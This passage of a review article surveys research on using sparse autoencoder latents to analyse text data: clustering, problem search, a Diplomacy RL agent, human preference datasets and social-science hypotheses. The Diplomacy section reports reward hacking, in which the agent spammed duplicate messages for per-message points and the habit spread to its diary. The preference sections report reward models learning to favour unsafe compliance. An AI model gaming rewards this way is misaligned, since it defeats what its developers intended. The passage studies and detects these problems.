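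GPT-4o then wrote 185 new role-play prompts, and all five models responded to them. Newer models described objects this way more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. This result is more convincing than the general trends because the search didn't use these prompts.

### Grouping documents by style

Clustering algorithms group documents without predefined categories. With ordinary text embeddings, the groups usually reflect subject matter. SAE embeddings let researchers choose what counts as similar by keeping some latents and ignoring the rest.

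Jiang and colleagues measure the similarity of two documents by the Jaccard index of their tags:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of latents that fire in each document, so the index is the number of tags both documents have divided by the number that either has. In the earlier example with the dog, the vet and the sum, documents A and B share two of three tags, so their similarity is 0.67. Documents A and C share one of four, which gives 0.25. If we keep only the question latent, A and C become identical, and A and B have nothing in common.

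The researchers applied this to 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject: time and distance, money, and counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions produced much the same groups, even when instructed to group by reasoning style. Using only the 500 latents whose labels best matched "step by step reasoning" produced different groups. Solutions in the first used words such as "First" and "Then", those in the second used connectives such as "so" and "since", and those in the third went straight through the calculations.

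A language model checked the groups by assigning each solution to one of them, using only the groups' descriptions. It agreed with the SAE's grouping for 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions in the three groups, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. For groups made with ordinary embeddings, agreement was 42%, 94% and 98%. So the SAE's style groups are real, but the boundaries between them are unclear. They also describe how the solutions are worded, which may not reflect the reasoning behind them.

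Clustering can give trivial results if you don't choose latents first. When the team clustered film descriptions using the whole dictionary, one group consisted of summaries that begin with "A" or "An". Choosing latents doesn't always help. On tweets with known sentiments and emotions, neither SAE embeddings nor ordinary ones reproduced the labels. One likely reason is that every latent counts equally, so if a dictionary has many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness instead of the labeled emotions.

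### Searching for a suspected problem

A researcher who already suspects a problem can also use latents to search for it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, such as "the model admits it lacks information". Their method finds latents with labels similar to the query, has a language model rank them, and adds up their activations in each document. The strongest baseline has a language model write phrases that a matching text might contain, then finds documents similar to those phrases using ordinary embeddings.

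They scored each ranking by mean average precision, which approaches 1 as the matching documents move to the top. The SAE was better on chatbot answers (0.418 against 0.373), reasoning traces (0.409 against 0.333) and short stories (0.468 against 0.406), and worse on users' prompts (0.361 against 0.412). The two methods scored almost the same on the Pile and on biology abstracts. Combining the two rankings gave the best result on every collection except the reasoning traces.

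The scores behind these averages vary widely between queries. For prompts that mix several languages, the SAE scored 0.810 and the baseline 0.235. For sexually explicit text in the Pile, the SAE scored only 0.063 and the baseline 0.436, so the baseline would be much better for removing such text from training data. The SAE may have done poorly here partly because the supplier removed many latents for harmful content.

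### Agents learning to play Diplomacy

All of these texts were at most 2,048 tokens long. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied latents to much longer records to follow how a model's behaviour changes during training. The model, Qwen3-235B, learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. The model earned points mainly for gaining territory.

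The team trained the model twice, for 25 steps each time. It improved in one run but plateaued in the other. For most of the analysis, they used 900 games of about 50,000 tokens each from the successful run. The reader model was Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents. They counted activations only in text the agent wrote, so that messages from the game or other players wouldn't distort the results.

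For each latent, they then computed the correlation between its activation in a game and the training step. Single latents were often too narrow to be interesting, so a language model grouped similar ones. One group showed that the agent, which played France, had begun to talk like Napoleon, with royal titles and references to its empire. Other groups concerned ultimatums, corrupted text and switching to foreign languages mid-negotiation.

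A rising latent is weak evidence on its own here, since about 60% of all latents were positively correlated with the training step. Length may explain part of this, because one of the team's measures was the sum of a latent's activations, which grows when the agent writes more. The Napoleon group has better support, because related keywords also became more frequent and the agent's messages became more similar to the latents' labels.

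#### Duplicate messages

One latent fired when the agent sent the same message repeatedly, probably because the agent earned 0.02 points for every message during certain phases of the game. This is reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent also wrote duplicate entries in its private diary, although this earned no reward. A second latent tracked this behaviour, and a text search confirmed both patterns. The habit had apparently spread from a rewarded action to a similar, unrewarded one. A developer who checked only the rewarded action would have missed the duplicate diary entries.

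#### The failed run

The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9. Yan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on 20 latents to tell which run a game came from. From step 6 its AUC was at least 0.8, and after step 9 it was almost perfect. Most of the signal came from one latent, which fired when the agent correctly used a tool to end a phase of the game. The agent learned to use this tool only in the successful run.

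The researchers present this as a warning that came three steps before the rewards diverged. It did reveal a plausible reason for the failure. But they already knew which run had failed when they fitted the classifier, and two runs can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with success. To show that the latent predicts failure, they would need to test it on new runs. Counting how often the agent called the tool would have been simpler and might have given the same warning, if someone had thought to do it.

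#### Are the hypotheses any use?

Yan and colleagues compared their latents with a second method, in which language models summarise each game and then each training step, and finally propose hypotheses about the whole run. They tested the hypotheses from both methods in three ways.

In the first test, an LLM judge saw two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which was later. It did this once with a hypothesis and once without. The judge did significantly better with the hypothesis for 90% of the latent groups (26 of 29), 45% of the single latents and 21% of the hypotheses from summaries.

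The 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the passages weren't both random. If the hypothesis said that imperial language increases, the late passage came from text where the imperial latents fired strongly, while the early one could come from anywhere. A judge could then answer correctly by picking the passage with imperial language, even if such language had not increased. The researchers report similar average gains, of 7 to 8 points, when both passages were random, but they don't give a separate figure for latent groups. Short passages also disadvantage the summaries, since a plan that unfolds over a whole game won't be visible in 250 tokens.

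In the second test, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from. They found 90% of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, compared with 85% of those from latent groups and 63% of those from single latents. Summaries had done worst with the LLM judge.

Then 32 volunteers tried the task with the two passages. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from latents improved on this, but only one of the six from summaries did. The most useful one, about dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy to 100%. The one about foreign languages lowered it to 20%, although it had been very helpful to the LLM judge. Several passages the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. With about 15 responses per hypothesis, the individual figures are very uncertain.

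For the third test, Yan and colleagues added descriptions of ten of the behaviours, with three examples of each, to an untrained model's prompt and had it play as France. Its average score was 14.2% higher than with the standard prompt (43.65 against 38.20). They report ten games in each condition and a p-value of 0.006. But their test statistic, 2.91, matches their averages and spreads only if there were 20 games in each condition. With ten, it would be about 2.06, and the p-value would be slightly above 0.05.

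It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to latents. Two of the ten behaviours, a focus on attacking Germany and a willingness to take risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. The control prompt contained no advice, so ten sensible tips from a Diplomacy handbook might have worked just as well.

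## What do latents show about human preference data?

Chatbot developers collect preference data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They usually train a reward model on the choices, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. In the standard formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

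$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is chosen over B is σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

People may pick answers for reasons that a developer doesn't want a chatbot to learn from, and the reward model will learn from those choices anyway. Such a choice can't be wrong in the way that a grammar label can, because it only records what someone picked.

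### Early work on preference models

Smith and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such reasons inside a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. They trained SAEs on the model's activations, took the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest difference in score, and estimated how much each latent contributed to the scores.

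Latents for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the score, while latents for thanks raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised that answer's score.

One reader of the post then counted the HH-RLHF pairs in which only one answer contained "https://". It was the rejected answer in 940 pairs and the chosen one in 199. So the model had probably learned to penalize web addresses from the data, where a text search could find the pattern without an SAE. Another reader asked whether reading the high-scoring answers would have led to the same findings, but the post has no such baseline.

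### Tagging the difference between two answers

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies SAEs directly to the preference data, without a reward model. Its method, WIMHF, builds on HypotheSAEs, the 2025 method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome. WIMHF has three steps.

The first is to find out how the answers differ. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one vector from the other:

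$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

They then train an SAE to rebuild $e_\Delta$ from 32 latents, with four active on average. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the latents can be negative. If a latent stands for emojis, a positive value means answer A has more of them, a negative value means B has more, and zero means no difference. When they allowed only positive values, the SAE tended to learn each concept twice, once for each answer.

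A dictionary of 32 latents is tiny, but pairs of answers seem to differ in fairly few ways, and larger dictionaries predicted people's choices no better. They did contain more concepts. On Community Alignment, one of the study's seven datasets, 128 latents gave 72 distinct concepts with reliable labels, compared with 24 for the standard 32. Someone looking for rare problems might want the larger dictionary, even though more of its latents are redundant.

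The second step is to label the latents. A language model reads five pairs on which a latent is strongly active and describes the difference between the answers. It does this five times with different pairs, and the researchers keep the label with the highest fidelity, which is the correlation between the latent's values and a second model's verdicts. The second model reads 300 held-out pairs on which the latent is active and decides which answer fits the label better (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither). The researchers drop latents whose correlation is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

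This test is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 latents, a label can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it misses most of what makes the latent active. The average fidelity was 0.33, so it is important to read the pairs behind a label before relying on it, as Movva and colleagues recommend. Simpler methods still did worse. On average, 19.6 of the 32 SAE latents passed, compared with 4.9 of 32 directions from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports a similar gap on a different collection of pairs, 18 against 4.

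The third step brings in the choices. For each latent $j$, a logistic regression predicts whether people chose answer A:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's value, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the answers. Including length matters because people often prefer longer answers, and many other properties correlate with length. But each regression contains only one latent, so two latents that often occur together can both appear to explain the same preference.

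Movva and colleagues report each result as the difference in answer A's win rate between pairs in which A has more of the property and pairs in which B has more, at equal length. Since the order of the answers is random, a difference of −31 points for refusals means that the answer that refuses wins roughly 34% or 35% of the time, not 19% (50 minus 31).

### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps identify a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its answers differ, without using people's choices. The third step identifies its expressed preferences, the differences that predict what people chose. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, the choices can't show whether people want religious answers, no matter how many people vote.

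*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, the preference data can't distinguish these two groups.

This problem affects real datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment had one model write four answers at once, with an instruction to make them represent "diverse values".

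PRISM's latents are mostly about style, tone, and whether the answer engages with the question, for example whether it gives any substantive information about abortion. Community Alignment's are more often about content, such as sustainability, luxury, tradition or social justice. So PRISM's 21 models produced less variety in values than the one model used for Community Alignment, which was asked for variety.

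Zhang and colleagues had already measured this gap another way. They had a language model judge whether sets of four answers to everyday prompts included at least one that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief. On average, 15% of sets did, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for diverse values. For answers that emphasise economic and physical security, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

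Their test is more direct, but they had to choose the values beforehand. An SAE can reveal how answers vary without a list of values, and a developer can run it as soon as the answers have been generated. If the answers all express similar values, the developer can generate new ones before paying people to compare them. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, so finding such a gap afterwards would be expensive. But a missing latent doesn't prove that a value is missing, because 32 latents cover only the most common differences. For a value that matters, it makes sense to also count the answers that express it.

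### What people chose

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. In LMArena, visitors to a website vote between the answers of two models. The Reddit data compares comments by their upvotes, and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. This table gives the largest effect in each direction, in percentage points of win rate (HH-RLHF has ties for both):

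| Dataset | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
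| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal reply (−34) |

Many of these are unsurprising, but the result for refusals in LMArena is worrying. The researchers read the pairs with the strongest activations and found that one model had typically refused a toxic or sexual request while the other had complied, and that voters almost always chose the response that complied. A separate latent showed that avoiding sexual content lowered the win rate by 14 points. This effect remained after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so voters weren't just annoyed at being refused.

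Other researchers had already found that training on LMArena data makes models less safe. The latents suggest why and identify the votes responsible.

A strong effect can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest this was because sustainability had little to do with the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability in answers where it is relevant.

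On average, annotators in Community Alignment strongly prefer lists over prose, but they also differ more on this preference than on any other. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate coefficient and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve. For prose, the curve has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, which implies that about 18% of annotators have a positive coefficient and prefer prose. Adjusting this one coefficient for each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, improved the AUC for predicting their other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but a developer could personalise formatting in this way without personalising political content.

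### Mixing datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets. To see whether the datasets reflect the same preferences, Movva and colleagues picked 12 general properties and had an LLM judge look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. They needed a judge because each dataset has its own SAE, so the latents aren't directly comparable.

Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators disliked more than any other property.

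Refusals show what can go wrong when such data is mixed. In LMArena, the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points, so the refusing answer wins about 57% of the time. These are only roughly the same property, but if we treat them as one and mix equal numbers of such pairs, refusals win about 46% of the time. A reward model trained on the mixture could learn to score refusals slightly lower, even for the kind of request where HH-RLHF's annotators preferred them. It could also learn to tell the datasets apart by prompt style, and score refusals higher only when a prompt resembles those in HH-RLHF.

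The label "chosen" can mean different things in different datasets. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a language model to classify the answers in two datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because "chosen" only means the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Someone who combined these datasets and treated every chosen answer as a good example would train on a lot of harmful text.

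WIMHF would not reveal this problem. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's removes most of what the two answers have in common, so a pair of unsafe answers may not activate any latent. An auditor should therefore also tag each answer separately.

### How much do the latents explain?

Movva and colleagues checked the latents in three ways. First, they used all 32 to predict people's choices. Across five datasets, the average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. The latents achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is good given that only about four are active for each pair.

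But the average conceals large differences:

| Dataset | SAE latents | Embedding difference | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |

For LMArena, the latents capture nearly everything the reward model does. For HH-RLHF, they capture less than a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss most of what it learns from that dataset. Much of what they miss is already absent from the embeddings, so a better SAE couldn't recover it.

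Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they predicted the choices of language models instead of people. SAE latents predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of 0.61. Methods that first trained a neural network on the choices reached 0.81, but at most six of their 32 components had reliable labels.

The second check used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. An LLM judge compared 5,000 of these explanations, which the SAE had never seen, with the latents. It found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active latents, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

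The 33.3% shows that the matching was generous, though. The judge was told to ignore direction, so an annotator's reason for liking an answer, such as that it discussed AI, would match a latent labelled "does not discuss AI". Inactive latents are also an easy comparison, because they represent things that hardly differ between the two answers, and people rarely give those as reasons.

Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 latents that predicted choices. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. The 47 came from the ten strongest latents in each of five datasets, so the ratings don't apply to weaker latents. The raters didn't see results from any other method.

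A separate comparison tested WIMHF's top ten properties for each of five datasets against those from Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to read individual pairs and propose principles that explain the choices. Of the 50 properties from each method, 43 from WIMHF and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. In a regression that included both sets, 34 and 21 were significant, respectively. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers, but it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its properties remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of WIMHF's.

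### Reversing 1,000 votes

Having found the LMArena problem, Movva and colleagues tried to fix it:

1. Rank the LMArena pairs by the absolute value of the refusal latent, so that the clearest cases of one answer refusing and the other complying come first.
2. Swap "chosen" and "rejected" for the top pairs, up to 1,000 of them. In nearly all of these, the refusal then becomes the chosen answer.
3. Train a Llama 3.2 3B reward model on the changed data, and another on the original data.
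4. Test both on RewardBench 2.

In the safety part of RewardBench 2, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt. Three comply with the request, and the one that doesn't should get the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, far below chance, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answers. The model trained with 1,000 votes reversed scored 46.2%. This is a gain of 37 percentage points, to about five times the original score, not a gain of 37% as the paper's abstract states. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

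This is good evidence that the votes caused much of the problem, because only the votes changed. But 46.2% is still a poor score, since many leading reward models exceed 90%. The safety test also rewards the behaviour that the repair added, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score on it. The other parts of the benchmark mostly compare good answers with incorrect or off-topic ones, so they probably wouldn't show whether the repaired model had begun to favour refusing harmless requests.

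Some of the reversals are debatable. One of the strongest examples is a request for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the interview and the other refused. A developer might reasonably agree with the voters. Deleting such pairs would be more cautious than reversing them, because it would remove the voters' preference without teaching the opposite one.

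Movva and colleagues don't report trying to delete the pairs, or to choose them in a simpler way. Many refusals contain phrases such as "I can't assist with that", so a text search would find a lot of them. The latent may have been useful mainly for showing that refusals were worth looking for.

*SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has a better comparison, though its gains are smaller. It trained an SAE on a reward model's activations and used 32 safety-related latents to score each pair in two safety datasets. A low score meant that the chosen answer looked no safer than the rejected one. Deleting the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on an older safety benchmark from 94.9% to 96.5%. Deleting random pairs gave 94.3%, and deleting pairs chosen by the reward model's own scores gave 94.5%. Performance on ordinary chat didn't suffer. Because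 accuracy was already high, it is hard to say how much this would help on a dataset as flawed as LMArena.

LMArena's votes also determine a widely used ranking of chatbots, with ratings calculated from wins and losses, like chess players' Elo ratings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. So a model's original rating depended partly on how often it refused.

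Replacing the voters with language models would introduce the models' own preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues had three models judge 27,734 pairs that people had already judged. For fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests, the change in win rate was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges than with people, which is what a developer worried about safety would want. But all three models also favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people slightly preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty.

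### Reasons and correctness

All the expressed preferences are correlations. If answers with headings also tend to be better organised, a latent for headings will predict people's choices even if nobody cares about headings. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, compare this to a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The choice alone is consistent with preferring smaller classes or preferring the name that comes first in the alphabet, though we assume the reason was something like class size.

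One suggestion is to ask people. After each choice, a system describes in words what it would infer about the person's preferences, and the person can correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, these corrections could improve predictions of choices the system hadn't seen. Another option would be to change only one property of an answer and see whether people choose differently.

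Correlations are enough for anticipating what a reward model will learn, but a researcher who wants to know what people value needs stronger evidence.

WIMHF also reveals little about whether people choose correct answers. If one answer gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and another gives Sydney, the difference between their embeddings reflects the two cities, but probably not which answer is right. Movva and colleagues expected this, which is one reason they removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. If LMArena voters tend to prefer confident mistakes to hesitant but correct answers, the latents might show that voters prefer confidence, but not that the answers they chose were wrong.

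## What have latents revealed in social science, images and biology?

HypotheSAEs, the method that WIMHF builds on, generates hypotheses about which properties of texts predict an outcome. Movva and colleagues applied it to clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of the politician giving a speech.

### Where the outcome comes in

The method trains an SAE on text embeddings, uses Lasso to pick the latents that best predict the outcome, and has a language model label those latents. The outcome matters mainly in the Lasso step.

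The first step doesn't use the outcome, so the latents cover whatever varies in the texts. Methods that search for predictive concepts from the start tend to find the same few strong ones repeatedly.

In practice, the outcome also slightly influences the first step, because Movva and colleagues tried dictionaries of several sizes and kept the one whose latents best predicted the outcome on validation data. They chose 4,096 latents for speeches in Congress but only 32 for one set of Wikipedia articles. This doesn't invalidate their results, since they tested the hypotheses on other texts, but someone without an outcome would have to choose the size another way.

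In the third step, the language model compares texts where a latent fires strongly with texts where it fires weakly. For the smaller datasets, the researchers drew the strong examples from a wider range to avoid labels that were too narrow.

### What a label can lose

The inequality introduced earlier limits how much worse a label can predict the outcome than its latent does. The full version also limits how much better the label can do:

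$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the same penalty as before, which depends mainly on the smaller of the label's precision and recall.

In the earlier example, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85 gave a penalty of 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. Suppose the latent fires on 500 of 10,000 headlines, and the label fits 425 of these and misses 75. Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the missed headlines contribute at most 75/500 = 0.15 to the average outcome of the 500, so leaving them out can lower the estimate by at most that much. The label also fits about 47 headlines on which the latent doesn't fire, which can distort its average by at most 0.10. Movva and colleagues prove that only the larger of these two errors counts. Dividing by 0.95 accounts for the effect of the same headlines on the average of all the others.

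The penalty has to be rescaled for outcomes on another scale. Restaurant ratings run from one to five stars, a range of four, so a penalty of 0.16 becomes about 0.63 stars.

With real labels, the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The researchers generated ten labels for each of 20 latents from restaurant reviews and measured the labels' fidelity by F1. The best labels had a median F1 of only 0.79. The smaller of precision and recall can't exceed F1, so the penalty for a label with that score is at least 0.21. Of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines, 14 have separation scores between 0.09 and 0.16. If their latents are about as predictive as the hypotheses, the inequality guarantees nothing for these 14, and the evidence has to come from testing the labels on new texts.

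Still, the inequality is a useful guide to choosing labels. The hypotheses together explained 76% of the variation in ratings with the best label for each latent, compared with 61% with the worst. One latent's best label, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 10% of the variation by itself, while its worst label, about restaurants responding to complaints, explained almost nothing.

### Recovering known topics

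Movva and colleagues first tested the method on data with a known answer. They took 11,979 Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into topics, marked every article in the five most common topics as positive, and used each method to generate five hypotheses. A perfect set of hypotheses would identify the five topics.

HypotheSAEs produced hypotheses close to the true topics. It identified episodes of *The Simpsons*, with an F1 of 0.92 between the articles that fit the hypothesis and those in the topic. Its hypothesis was New York State routes when the topic was roads in the northeastern United States (0.71), and historical battles when the topic was military history since 1800 (0.36). A language model judged "hurricanes or tropical storms" to be the same as the true topic, but the F1 was only 0.52, perhaps because the topic covers only Atlantic storms.

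The researchers repeated the test with 15 Wikipedia topics and with five topics of US bills. They compared HypotheSAEs with three rivals. BERTopic groups text embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model examples with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses. These are the average F1 scores:

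| Test | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 topics | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| US bills, 5 topics | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The advantage of at least 0.06 given in the paper's abstract is correct for the average over the three tests, but on bills HypotheSAEs led BERTopic by only 0.02, and BERTopic's descriptions there were closer to the true topics. This is a hard comparison for HypotheSAEs because BERTopic was designed to find topics. The task is also unusual, since social scientists would rarely expect an outcome to depend on exactly five topics.

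### Results on real outcomes

For the main test, each method proposed 20 hypotheses about each of three real datasets. A hypothesis counted as significant if it still predicted the outcome in held-out texts when a regression included the other 19:

| Outcome | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Restaurant ratings | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
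| Party of the speaker | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Total of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training texts because running them on the full datasets would have been too expensive. This might have hurt their results on the reviews and speeches, but it can't explain the result on headlines, where the gap was widest and every method had the full training set of about 8,800 pairs.

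The count favors varied hypotheses, which is reasonable for a method meant to suggest ideas. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly with hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs pointed to food poisoning and dishonest business practices, but some of its hypotheses also overlapped. Six of its 15 significant hypotheses about restaurants concern bad service or badly behaved staff.

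HypotheSAEs was also much cheaper than the two rivals that rely most on language models. These are the figures for the speeches, at OpenAI's prices in January 2025:

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one label per latent | 8 minutes | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 9.6 hours | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 15.1 hours | $69.92 |

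The reason is that HypoGeniC and NLParam use a language model to check every hypothesis against every training text, while HypotheSAEs uses one only to label the chosen latents and test those labels. The version in the second row skips the test and uses the first label the model generates. It produced 14 significant hypotheses about the speeches instead of 15, so generating and testing extra labels made little difference on this dataset.

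Movva and colleagues also measured where predictive information gets lost between the embeddings and the final labels. For headlines, the biggest loss came from replacing the embeddings with latents, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. A larger dictionary didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. For restaurant reviews, the main loss came from replacing latents with labels. For speeches, the only loss came from keeping just 20 latents, which suggests that some of the others were predictive too. A researcher can use the same comparison to decide whether to collect more texts, write better labels or ask for more hypotheses.

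### What made people click

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing articles. It showed visitors different headlines for the same article at random and recorded the clicks. For each article, the researchers compared the headline with the highest click rate and the one with the lowest. These are some of the significant hypotheses, with positive scores for properties that predict more clicks:

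| Property of the headline | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Mentions photography or images | +0.26 |
| Mentions discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| Asks the reader a question | −0.12 |
| Mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
| Mentions actions that benefit a community | −0.16 |

Earlier researchers counted words from dictionaries of emotional terms and found that negative words increased clicks and positive words reduced them. The latents show more specifically that embarrassment and offensive behaviour attracted readers, while good deeds put them off.

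Marketing researchers had also used a language model to propose five hypotheses about this dataset, and had people check them. The five hypotheses predicted the better headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant when the regression included the earlier five.

Visitors saw the headlines at random, so differences in clicks between two headlines for the same article are due to the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that the question, for example, put readers off. An editor could test that by writing pairs of headlines that differ only in the question.

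### What distinguished Republicans from Democrats

The speeches come from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which is used to get procedural requests approved without a vote. Details of Senate votes and hearings and mentions of illegal immigration were also signs of a Republican speaker. Democrats were more likely to criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, the national debt, and the administration's handling of the Iraq war.

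Some of these differences reflect who held power more than what the parties believed. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and the majority party does most of the scheduling. Under a Democratic majority and president, procedural language would probably point to Democrats, and criticism of the administration to Republicans. These latents are therefore shortcuts for someone who wants to know what the parties stand for. Adding speeches from other Congresses and comparing the parties within each one would help separate power from beliefs.

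Hypotheses generated from latents improved on an older method of predicting a speaker's party. In 2016, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74. After controlling for the phrases, 28 of the 33 remained significant.

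The hypotheses are also easier to understand than the phrases. The list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, but we can't tell from the phrase alone whether Democrats were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding latent is labeled "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

### Naming concepts in images

An SAE can tag photos the same way it tags text if a neural network first turns them into activations. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, so a photo of a dog and the word "dog" end up close together.

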